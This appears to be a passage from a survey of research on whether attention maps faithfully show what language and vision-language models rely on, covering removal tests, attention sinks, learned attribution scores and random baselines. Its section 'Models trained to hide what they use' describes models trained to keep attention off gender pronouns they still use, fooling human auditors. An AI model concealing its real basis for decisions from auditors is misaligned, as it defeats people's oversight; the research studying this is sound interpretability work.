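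In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues tested a model that divides each picture into regions around objects. When they removed the 10% of regions with the most attention, the model became more confident in its original answer, such as "donut", for many questions. In some of these cases, the attention weights closely matched the sizes of the regions' effects. The output did depend on those regions, but someone who sees a bright patch on the attention map will think the region supported the answer, when it actually lowered the model's confidence in it.

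Raw attention scored much higher than random scores on comprehensiveness in the same transformers, 0.136 against 0.028. The two results are compatible because comprehensiveness removes between 5% and 50% of the inputs, while the violation test removes only one. The most-attended inputs supported the answer as a group, but the top input alone was barely better than a random pick. The violation test also does not measure the size of the change, so an input with almost no effect will fail about half the time. A failure rate near 50% is therefore expected if the top input often has no real effect, and later work on larger models found many such inputs.

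### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of the attention regardless of the input's content. In language models, it is often the first token or a punctuation mark. Kang and colleagues found that some background patches are the equivalent in vision-language models, and that removing the text tokens' attention to these patches caused little loss. The patches have extreme values at a few fixed positions in their vectors, as does the token that marks the start of the text. They also measured how much each patch adds to the text tokens' vectors by multiplying its attention weight by the content it passes on. The sinks added much less than other patches despite their large weights.

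This counts against the claim about the ranking at the top of the map. It can happen because a token's attention weight depends on its key and not on its value. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, tested the two separately in four vision-language models. They blocked the original sink and copied its key to another token in the prompt. In one model, attention to that token rose from about 0.02% to at least 3%. When they copied the sink's value instead, attention hardly changed.

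Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten recent models from four families, using questions about small objects in large pictures where the object's position is known. They defined a sink as an image token outside the object's box that gets at least 100 times its equal share of the attention within the image. In seven of the models, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, a few sinks held between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image. The sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. The direction of the keys separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models, while the size of the tokens' vectors worked only in some.

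They then adjusted the sinks' keys so they no longer stood out in that direction, and left the values unchanged. In the four models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, most of the freed attention went back to the text sink rather than to the object. The models gave the same answer as before in 94% to 99% of cases, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the strongest layer, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention step's output (measured by vector length).

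This experiment leaves the input's content intact, unlike a deletion test, and tests whether the extra attention to those patches contributed to the answer. It therefore tests the claim about the mechanism, which is false for the brightest spots on these four models' maps. The adjustment also greatly improved the map. Before it, the most-attended image token never fell on the object in question, and afterwards it did so in 16% to 72% of pictures, depending on the model. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang, Martin and colleagues used the map to choose a part of the picture to enlarge. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and 10% with the adjusted map.

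Sinks aren't always useless, though. In the Gemma-4 models, most layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens pass on content of ordinary size, and adjusting their keys noticeably changed the models' output, including 15% of answers in the 12-billion-parameter version.

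Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found another kind of sink that carries useful information. A vision-language model usually has a separate vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. In LLaVA-1.5, a model of this type, the encoder produces around three to five tokens per image with unusually long vectors, and the language model gives each of them about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. Luo and colleagues tested what these sink tokens contain by passing each one through the language model in isolation and looking at the words it produced. For pictures of cats, the sink tokens were strongly associated with "cat", and other tokens were much less so.

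Luo and colleagues also ran the model with only the encoder's sinks as its visual input, and with everything except those sinks. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions about simple pictures as a whole. Removing the sinks improved its results on questions about details in complex pictures. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have confused the two kinds of sink. Kang and colleagues identified their sinks by the extreme values typical of the language model, but the encoder's sinks have extreme values at other positions. The blocking test therefore probably left most of the encoder's sinks in place, in which case both findings can be right.

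Attention sinks in the encoder also make it harder to show that a region of the image mattered. A sink token may sit on a patch of plain background but hold a summary of the whole picture. Blocking attention to the token removes that summary and can lower performance, but this doesn't show that the background pixels at that spot mattered. Painting over those pixels might do no harm if the encoder can store the summary elsewhere.

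An ordinary removal test can also miss sinks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has about four sinks per image, which hold 66% of the attention within the image at the strongest layer. Suppose a picture has 1,000 patches and a tester removes the 10% with the most attention. This removes the four sinks and 96 other patches, and if the object is among those 96, accuracy falls well below what it would be after removing 100 random patches. The attention map passes the test, although two thirds of its attention is on patches that hardly matter. If the tester removed only the top four patches, accuracy could fall less than it would after removing four random ones. The number of removed patches may therefore partly explain why *Decompose, Look, and Reason* found a large effect from masking the most-attended regions, while Kang and colleagues found almost none from blocking the sinks.

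Deleting the sinks from a map doesn't fully correct the rest of it. Zhu and colleagues found that the keys of ordinary image and question tokens also point partly along the sink's direction or partly against it. Strengthening a component along this direction raised the token's attention on average, and strengthening a component against it lowered the attention. Two equally relevant patches can therefore get different weights for a reason that has little to do with the question. Maps also vary by layer. *SAGE* (2026) shows that the early and final layers of a vision-language model focused on nearly the same parts of an image for three different prompts, while the middle layers responded to the prompt, so a map from the last layer alone could look the same whatever the user asks.

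### Predicting removal effects from many heads

Attention weights can still contain useful information if some heads track the relevant inputs and others don't. A plain average counts a head that rests on a sink as much as a head that copies figures from the text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives every input part $i$ (a word or a sentence, say) the score

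$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_i^{(l,h)}$$

where $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to part $i$ while the model writes its response, and $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. A plain average is the special case where all the coefficients are equal.

To find the coefficients, the method takes 2,000 example texts and runs the model 32 times on each, removing about half of the parts at random each time. It removes a part by attention blocking, which leaves the words in the text but prevents other tokens from attending to them. For each run, the method adds up the scores of the remaining parts, and training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the probability of the original response (on a transformed scale). This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new text requires no removals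 and takes less than half the time of a single run.

In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and mentioned the kicker's other two, of 27 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the report. Attention averaged over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word, while AT2 picked out words related to the answer.

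Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on new texts in two ways. They removed the five highest-scoring parts and measured how much the log-probability of the response fell, and they checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of removing random sets of parts. AT2 beat the plain average on both measures. It was about as accurate as a method that runs many removals for every new text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

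Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the approach to images in four vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They divided each image into regions, such as objects or blocks of text, and learned one coefficient per attention head from the effects of blocking random sets of regions. The table gives their averages over five types of task for two of the models. The rank correlation is between predicted and actual removal effects, and the drop is the fall in log-probability after blocking the five highest-scoring regions.

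| Ranking | Qwen3-VL-8B: rank correlation | Qwen3-VL-8B: drop | GLM-4.1V-9B: rank correlation | GLM-4.1V-9B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

A drop of 0.10 in log-probability lowers the probability by about 10%, a drop of 0.29 by about 25%, and a drop of 1.00 by about 63%. Average attention clearly beats random scores on this measure, so it finds regions that matter, but it misses many of the most important ones.

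Random scores have a rank correlation of 0.31 with the real effects, though it should be about zero. Region size is one possible cause. If each region's score is the sum of its patch scores, large regions will tend to score higher even when the patch scores are random, and blocking a large region usually does more harm. The correlation for average attention is only about 0.1 higher than for random scores, which is weak support for the claim about the ranking. For the learned coefficients, it is about 0.4 higher.

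These coefficients don't transfer between tasks as well as AT2's seem to. For Qwen3-VL, coefficients learned on mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.72 on other mathematics problems but only 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of all five task types removed most of this loss.

Both studies support the claim about the ranking for the learned scores, but not for the usual attention map, which has no such coefficients. They also provide little evidence about the mechanism. A head can have a large coefficient because its attention happens to follow the relevant inputs, even if other heads carry the information to the answer. To find out whether a head contributes to the answer, a tester would have to intervene on that head.

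Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that AT2 ignores interactions between inputs, because it predicts the effect of removing several parts by adding their separate scores. In the earlier film review with both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either word alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the model's output by 0.5. No pair of scores can predict all three results by addition.

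## Studies that change the attention weights themselves

Removal tests give only weak evidence for the claim about the mechanism, so some researchers keep the text fixed and change the attention weights. If a model classified a review as negative because it attended to "dreadful", moving that attention to another word should change the classification. Several groups ran such experiments in 2019, mostly on text classifiers in which a recurrent network feeds a single attention step. They found that changing the weights often had surprisingly little effect on the output, and they disagreed about what that proves.

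### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for a faithful attention map. The map's weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To check the agreement, they used the gradient (with the attention weights held fixed) and the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when they delete a single word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the rankings agree on half of the pairs. Most of their models had a recurrent network before the attention step, but they also trained simpler models that encode each word separately. Where the table gives a range, the values differ between predicted classes.

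| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, separate words | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

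A tau of 0.37 means attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order. Agreement is much higher when the model encodes words separately, so the mixing of words in the recurrent network probably causes much of the disagreement.

Tau probably understates the agreement about the words that matter most. A long review contains many words with almost no weight or effect. Their order is mostly noise, but tau counts every pair of words equally. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, instead used Pearson correlation, which depends mainly on the largest values. With similar recurrent models, they found correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on the newsgroup posts.

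Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They answered that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, yet the average agreement between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either. Attention therefore ranks words differently from both measures, although the disagreement may be mostly among the many unimportant words.

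For the other condition, they kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and for many texts the output hardly moved, even when the original map gave one word most of the attention. Then they searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search was

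$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha'), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the predicted probabilities, and its upper limit, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum.

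In one negative film review, the original attention map highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead but left the model's score at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so neither map explains it.

In one dataset of patients' hospital notes, when a model had found signs of diabetes, changing its attention weights did change its output, as the usual reading of attention would predict. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are decisive and that nothing else in the text can replace them.

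### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but not the experiments with alternative weights. They argue that the model learns to compute its attention weights jointly with its other parameters, so weights set by hand are not an explanation the model could have produced. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention step might assign their alternative weights a very low probability.

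The search was also so loosely constrained that failure would have been surprising. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce one number, the probability that the review is positive. It could also choose the weights for each review separately, without any rule connecting them across reviews. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers an explanation, not the only possible one, so a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

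Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) proposed four tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights for all words and retrains the model. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need attention for the task, and in their words "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On two datasets of news texts, F1 scores fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets.

Another test measured how much attention maps vary when the same model is trained eight times from different random starting points. On short film reviews (SST), the maps were similar across runs. On hospital notes without signs of diabetes, the maps already differed widely, so finding very different alternative weights for these notes is less impressive.

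They also tested whether the weights are useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combines the words with fixed weights taken from outside the network. If the recurrent model's attention were arbitrary, it should not help this network.

The last test corrects the flaw they saw in the original search. They trained a complete second model, an adversary, to match the first model's predictions while attending as differently as possible:

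$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the adversary's attention differ from the original model's. The adversary has to compute its attention weights from the text by one learned rule, as any normal model does. The table gives F1 scores from these tests.

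| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, learns its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, recurrent model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
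| Simple network, adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent model's ordinary attention weights than with weights it learned itself, on all four datasets. The ordinary weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, and this information isn't specific to one model.

The adversaries also succeeded, however. On IMDB, one scored 0.905, as good as the original model, though its weights were an average distance of 0.615 from the original's, out of a possible 0.69. When used in the simple network, its weights worked worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary attention learns something an adversary can't easily imitate. But it also means that a model can classify reviews just as well while its own attention, computed in the normal way, gives high weight to unhelpful words.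 Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that an attention map shows how the model reached its answer.

Manipulating attention was harder on the diabetes notes, where an adversary with the same $\lambda$ scored only 0.690, below the recurrent model with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original search greatly exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention, but that anyone using attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction should still be cautious.

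### Models trained to hide what they use

A person who wants to mislead an auditor doesn't need the most different attention possible, only a map that leaves out the incriminating words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to do this. They chose a set $I$ of forbidden words, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the attention on those words:

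$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

In one task, the label was the gender of the person in a biography, and the pronouns alone determined it. BERT's accuracy was 72.8% without the pronouns and 100% with them. When they were included, the pronouns received 80.8% of its attention, averaged over heads. After training with the penalty, they received less than 0.001%, and accuracy was 99.9%. The model was still using the pronouns, because it couldn't have scored so well without them.

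Pruthi and colleagues traced how the smaller models did this. In the recurrent model, the information moved to neighbouring positions before the attention step, so the model still classified over 99% of biographies correctly when they set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A model without a recurrent network can't pass information along this way. Its vectors for the forbidden words became much longer instead, so a tiny weight could still have a large effect. Setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

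The same result appeared in a task where the relevant input is known exactly. A model that reverses a sequence of symbols should attend to the symbol it is about to copy. An ordinary model gave that symbol 94% of its attention, while a manipulated one gave it 0.01% and still reached 99.8% accuracy. Models without attention reached only 84.1%, so the manipulated model did benefit from its attention step. In some of the manipulated models, the attention map was off by one or two positions.

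In one task, the forbidden words were a whole film review and the only other text was an unrelated sentence. Small models had more trouble hiding their use of the forbidden words here. The recurrent model's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to keep attention off the review and still classify it accurately.

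They also showed three graduate students attention maps from models that use a short biography to guess whether someone is a physician or a surgeon, and that rely partly on gender. With the ordinary maps, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated maps, they thought it had influenced none, and they still rated the maps as fairly trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00 for the ordinary maps. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also hid the role of gender, but they got the lowest possible rating, 1.00, because they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word.

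These results don't show that ordinary models have misleading attention maps, since nobody trains those models to hide anything. But they do rule out attention as evidence in an audit when the auditor doesn't control the training. A removal test that used the manipulated map to choose which words to delete would also fail, because it would never delete the pronouns. Deleting the pronouns directly would probably reveal that the model relies on them.

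### Zeroing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith asked a narrower question. They set aside whether attention explains the whole model and tested only whether it ranks the vectors that enter the attention step. They set the largest weight, $\alpha_{i^*}$, to zero and renormalised the rest so that they summed to one again:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_{i^*}} \quad \text{for } j \neq i^*$$

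With the weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 for "a dreadful film", zeroing "dreadful" and renormalising gives 0.27 for "a" and 0.73 for "film". Without renormalisation, the combined vector would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training, and the model's output might reflect this shrinkage rather than the missing word.

They did the same with a randomly chosen weight and compared the effects. The models sorted texts into five or ten classes, and in the main results the final attention step weighed whole sentences rather than words. On Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, the results were:

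| Which erasure changed the decision? | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Only the largest weight | 8.7% |
| Only the random weight | 1.3% |
| Both | 0.5% |
| Neither | 89.6% |

On the Yahoo dataset, erasing the largest weight changed 9.2% of the decisions, and erasing a random one changed 1.8%. The most-attended sentence therefore matters more than a random one, but erasing it usually left the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the Yahoo texts average only about six sentences. One likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. On the other three datasets, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 88% of cases.

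A model's decision can stay the same even when its confidence falls a lot, so they also measured the change in the full set of output probabilities. The largest weight had more effect than the random one in the vast majority of cases, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

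To deal with redundancy, they erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few erasures. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of gradient and attention.

Ranking by attention usually found a smaller decision-changing set than random ordering. But in all 16 models that mixed words or sentences before the attention step, ranking by gradient found a smaller set than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of these models, it did so for more than half of the texts. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better than the gradient alone. Recurrent models with one attention step over hundreds of words often kept their decision until a large share of the words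 had been removed, far more than an attention map would visibly highlight.

In 14 of the 24 models tested, though, masking attention's top-ranked vector changed the decision more often than masking the gradient's. Attention is therefore reasonably good at identifying one important vector but much worse at identifying the set that a decision depends on. This is evidence against the claim about attention's ranking, but not against every use of the attention map. The comparison also can't show how far any of these rankings is from the best one, because finding the smallest set that changes the decision would require trying every combination.

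The result depended on how much the model mixed information between words before the attention step. Decisions changed sooner when it mixed information only between neighbouring words, and when it did no mixing, attention was generally as good as the gradient or better. Jain and Wallace saw the same pattern in their correlations.

### Making the weights matter

Mohankumar and colleagues gave a geometric reason why changing the weights has so little effect. Attention produces a weighted average of vectors, so if the vectors are nearly the same, changing the weights barely changes the average. Suppose a recurrent network has spread the meaning of "a dreadful film" across its three positions, giving them values of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1. The original weights give an output of about 2.16. Moving all the attention to "a" gives 2.0, and erasing "dreadful" gives 2.07. With the earlier example's values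 of 0.1, 3 and 0.5, erasing "dreadful" would have cut the output from about 2.1 to 0.4.

They measured this similarity with a score called conicity, the average cosine between each vector $h_i$ and the mean vector $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

The measure is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. In ordinary recurrent models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On the diabetes notes it was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for vectors with random directions.

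"Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" trained recurrent models with a penalty on conicity, a measure of how closely the hidden-state vectors point in the same direction. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. When weights were erased in order of attention, far fewer had to be removed to change the model's decision on several datasets. Shuffling the weights also changed the output far more. On Yelp reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79. The share of attention on punctuation, which makes up 11% of the tokens, fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

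With this method, accuracy on questions about CNN articles fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, and on SNLI the correlation with gradients fell instead of rising. The method also can't make an existing model's attention map faithful, because the retrained model works differently. It is useful in the dispute mainly because it lets researchers test what caused the earlier results. The weights matter when the vectors differ, so those results came partly from the recurrent networks rather than from attention itself. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other fixes from the same period, including sparse attention, which concentrates the weights on fewer words, and training objectives for individual words.

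### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had missed the obvious question of why anyone should prefer attention to other methods. The goal in most of these papers is to tell a model's developers which input words a prediction depended on, and methods such as gradients or deleting one word at a time exist for exactly that purpose.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) find no good reason to use attention to measure how important each input word is to a prediction. Methods built for that purpose usually take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step of it, after information from different words has already mixed. Attention is convenient, but a gradient needs only a line of code and one extra pass through the model. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with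 gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

This argument is hard to rebut when the claim is about the region or the ranking. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of the alternatives give unintuitive results, and that a text with deleted words may be unlike anything in the model's training data. But attention weights don't solve those problems either. The learned scores of Cohen-Wang and colleagues use attention well and with little compute, but only because the researchers first measured the effects of many removals.

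The claim about the mechanism is different, because a gradient for an input word doesn't show which attention step carried the information. Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention inside a model is worth studying. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) goes further and suggests that attention may capture aspects of a model's behaviour that output-based tests don't reflect. That may be true, but an attention map defended this way can no longer be used as evidence of what the output depended on.

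### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The early experiments mostly used one kind of model and one kind of task. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that the results don't generalise. They altered the weights in models for several tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

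| Task | Normal score | Equal weights, also in training | Equal weights, only after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Simple questions (bAbI, one fact) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attention weights depend on. In a classifier that reads one text, attention acts as a gate that scales each word's contribution, and the model can work without it. In the other tasks, the weights also depend on a second text or on the part of the translation already produced.

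The collapse on sentence pairs, however, occurs because the second sentence in their equations influences the answer only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the model no longer receives that sentence, and its accuracy drops to 33.9%, which is chance for three options. This shows that the weights carry information needed for the task, but not that the most-attended words are the most important. Jain and Wallace found a tau of only 0.20 on questions about CNN articles, where the model depends on attention in the same way. This dependence may also explain why adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, trained for question answering and sentence pairs in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), didn't learn to attend differently.

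Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, layer by layer. Performance fell substantially on every task, including single-text classification, so the finding that shuffled weights hardly matter doesn't hold for transformers. But this is weak evidence that transformer attention maps are faithful, because shuffling a layer changes what every position gathers from every other, which would damage the model whether or not the map highlights the right words.

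Pruthi and colleagues' result holds for BERT, which hid its use of forbidden words better than the smaller models did. Alternative weights that give the same output also exist in four vision-language models, at least for attention sinks, since Zhang, Martin and colleagues moved attention away from the sinks and changed very few answers. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* repeats an old objection to changing a trained model's attention weights, arguing that doing so without retraining creates a state that doesn't correspond to any trained model. This objection is strongest when an altered model fails, because the unfamiliar state may have caused the failure, and weaker when the answers stay the same.

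*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to resolve the problem of alternative weights mathematically. It converts a set of attention weights into a new set, called efficient attention. Alternative weights from earlier work that gave the same predictions had the same efficient attention, and replacing one efficient attention with another did change the predictions. If this holds, the alternatives differed only in ways that had no effect on the model. But the result supports only the converted weights as explanations, since the original weights can still look completely different for the same computation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, says that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support.

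In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention in language models instead of removing it. They had found evidence that articles, prepositions and punctuation help models keep track of earlier text. For example, inserting commas at clause boundaries reduced the loss of accuracy over distance. They then added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens in four models with up to 3 billion parameters, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%.

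The extra attention did not significantly help GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. The larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the content of their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. However, the intervention was mild. In the smaller Llama model, average attention per token rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while most of the null results are for longer distances.

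*Reading Why* (2026) reports a close parallel to Serrano and Smith's finding about gradients, though none of these newer studies repeats their erasure test exactly. It deletes the single highest-ranked word from the input and counts how often the answer changes. In a model with standard softmax attention, the answer changed in 34% of cases when words were ranked by attention and in 40% when they were ranked by the product of attention and gradient. The product also did better in the two other models tested. No ranking could have reached 100%, because some answers stay the same whichever single word is deleted. Among the cases where some single deletion would have changed the answer, the top-ranked word was one whose deletion did so 61% of the time for attention and 72% for the product.

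## How random comparisons are chosen

Suppose masking the most-attended tenth of every picture in a test set lowers a model's accuracy by eight percentage points. If masking a random tenth lowers it by six, only the two-point difference is evidence that the attention map is faithful.

The random run rules out the explanation that any removal of that size would have done as much damage. But highly attended inputs may also differ from random ones by being close together, near the middle of the picture, or on the most detailed parts, and any of these could make their removal more harmful. A map that highlighted the centre of every photograph would beat random masking on most photo collections, because photographers tend to put their subject there, though it would contain no information about the model. The result therefore depends on how closely the random inputs resemble the attended ones in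 everything except attention.

A random score from one test also can't be reused in another. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the deletion area for a random order was 0.355 when black patches replaced the removed ones and 0.512 with attention blocking.

### Matching the amount

The tester has to decide how to measure "the same amount" of masking. Masking the same number of equal-sized square image patches also masks the same area, but this isn't true of regions that vary in size. Suppose a program divides a picture into 20 regions, and the five with the most attention cover 40% of it because larger regions receive more total attention. Five random regions cover 25% on average, so removing them will usually harm the model's performance less, even if attention is no guide to which regions matter.

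Studies choose random comparisons differently. ERASER deletes the same share of words under every ranking, and *Decompose, Look, and Reason* masks the same number of image regions. *AnswerMap* (2026) deletes the region that its map marks and asks the question again. It then does the same with a random region of equal size and compares how often the answer changes in each case.

Two masks of equal area can change an image by different amounts. Painting a white shirt black, for example, changes the pixel values far more than painting a dark doorway black. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand candlestick charts of prices, edits the part of the chart that the model reports as its evidence, then edits a matched control region. Its condition is stricter than equal area because both edits must displace the drawn shapes by the same amount. This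 is feasible for charts drawn by a program. With photographs, a tester can at least measure how much each mask changed the pixel values.

### Scattered patches or one block

The shape of the random mask can matter more than its size. Suppose a picture is divided into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, and the answer depends on a 2-by-2 target at least four patches from any edge. The tester masks 25 of the 256 patches.

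If the 25 patches are scattered at random, the chance of hitting at least one target patch is one minus the chance that all 25 fall among the other 252. To cover the whole target, four of the masked patches must be the target and the other 21 can be anywhere else:

$$P(\text{touch}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{252}{25}}{\binom{256}{25}} \approx 0.34, \qquad P(\text{cover}) = \frac{\binom{252}{21}}{\binom{256}{25}} \approx 0.00007$$

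A single block of 5 by 5 patches can go in 12 positions in each direction, or 144 in all. In each direction, six of the 12 positions overlap the target, and four of those contain it. The block therefore overlaps the target in 36 of the 144 positions and contains it in 16.

| Random mask | Touches the target | Covers all of it | Target patches masked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scattered patches | 34% | 0.007% | 0.39 |
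| One 5 by 5 block | 25% | 11% | 0.69 |

Whether the scattered mask or the block is the tougher comparison depends on how much of the target the model needs. If the model needs every patch, the scattered mask does slightly more harm. But part of a small target is often enough, since three quarters of a red ball still shows that the ball is red. If any one remaining patch is enough, the scattered mask almost never changes the answer, while the block changes it one time in nine.

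A map whose top 25 patches always form a block in a random place would contain no information about the picture or the model. It would still cover the target about 1,500 times as often as scattered masking does, and so would pass a test against scattered patches. Many real maps also highlight clusters, because neighbouring patches tend to show the same object. Scattered masking is therefore easy to beat when the evidence is small and compact.

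For large objects, the comparison is less lopsided and may reverse. Twenty-five separate black squares add false edges all over the picture and interrupt every large shape, which could do more harm than one connected hole.

Text has a similar problem. In most of the ERASER datasets, people marked whole sentences as evidence, but a random ranking scatters its deletions over the passage, so it will rarely destroy a sentence when only a few words are deleted. This makes it a weak baseline, and attention beat it by 0.003 on FEVER.

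Random blocks are also biased, because they cover the middle of the grid more often than the edges. A patch well inside the grid lies under 25 of the 144 possible blocks, or 17%, while a corner patch lies under only one. This is why the block masks more target patches on average than the scattered mask. A tester can remove the bias by letting blocks run off one edge and continue on the opposite one, which lowers the chance of covering the target from 11% to 6%. Moving the map's own mask to a random position, with the same wrapping at the edges, would keep its exact shape as well as its size.

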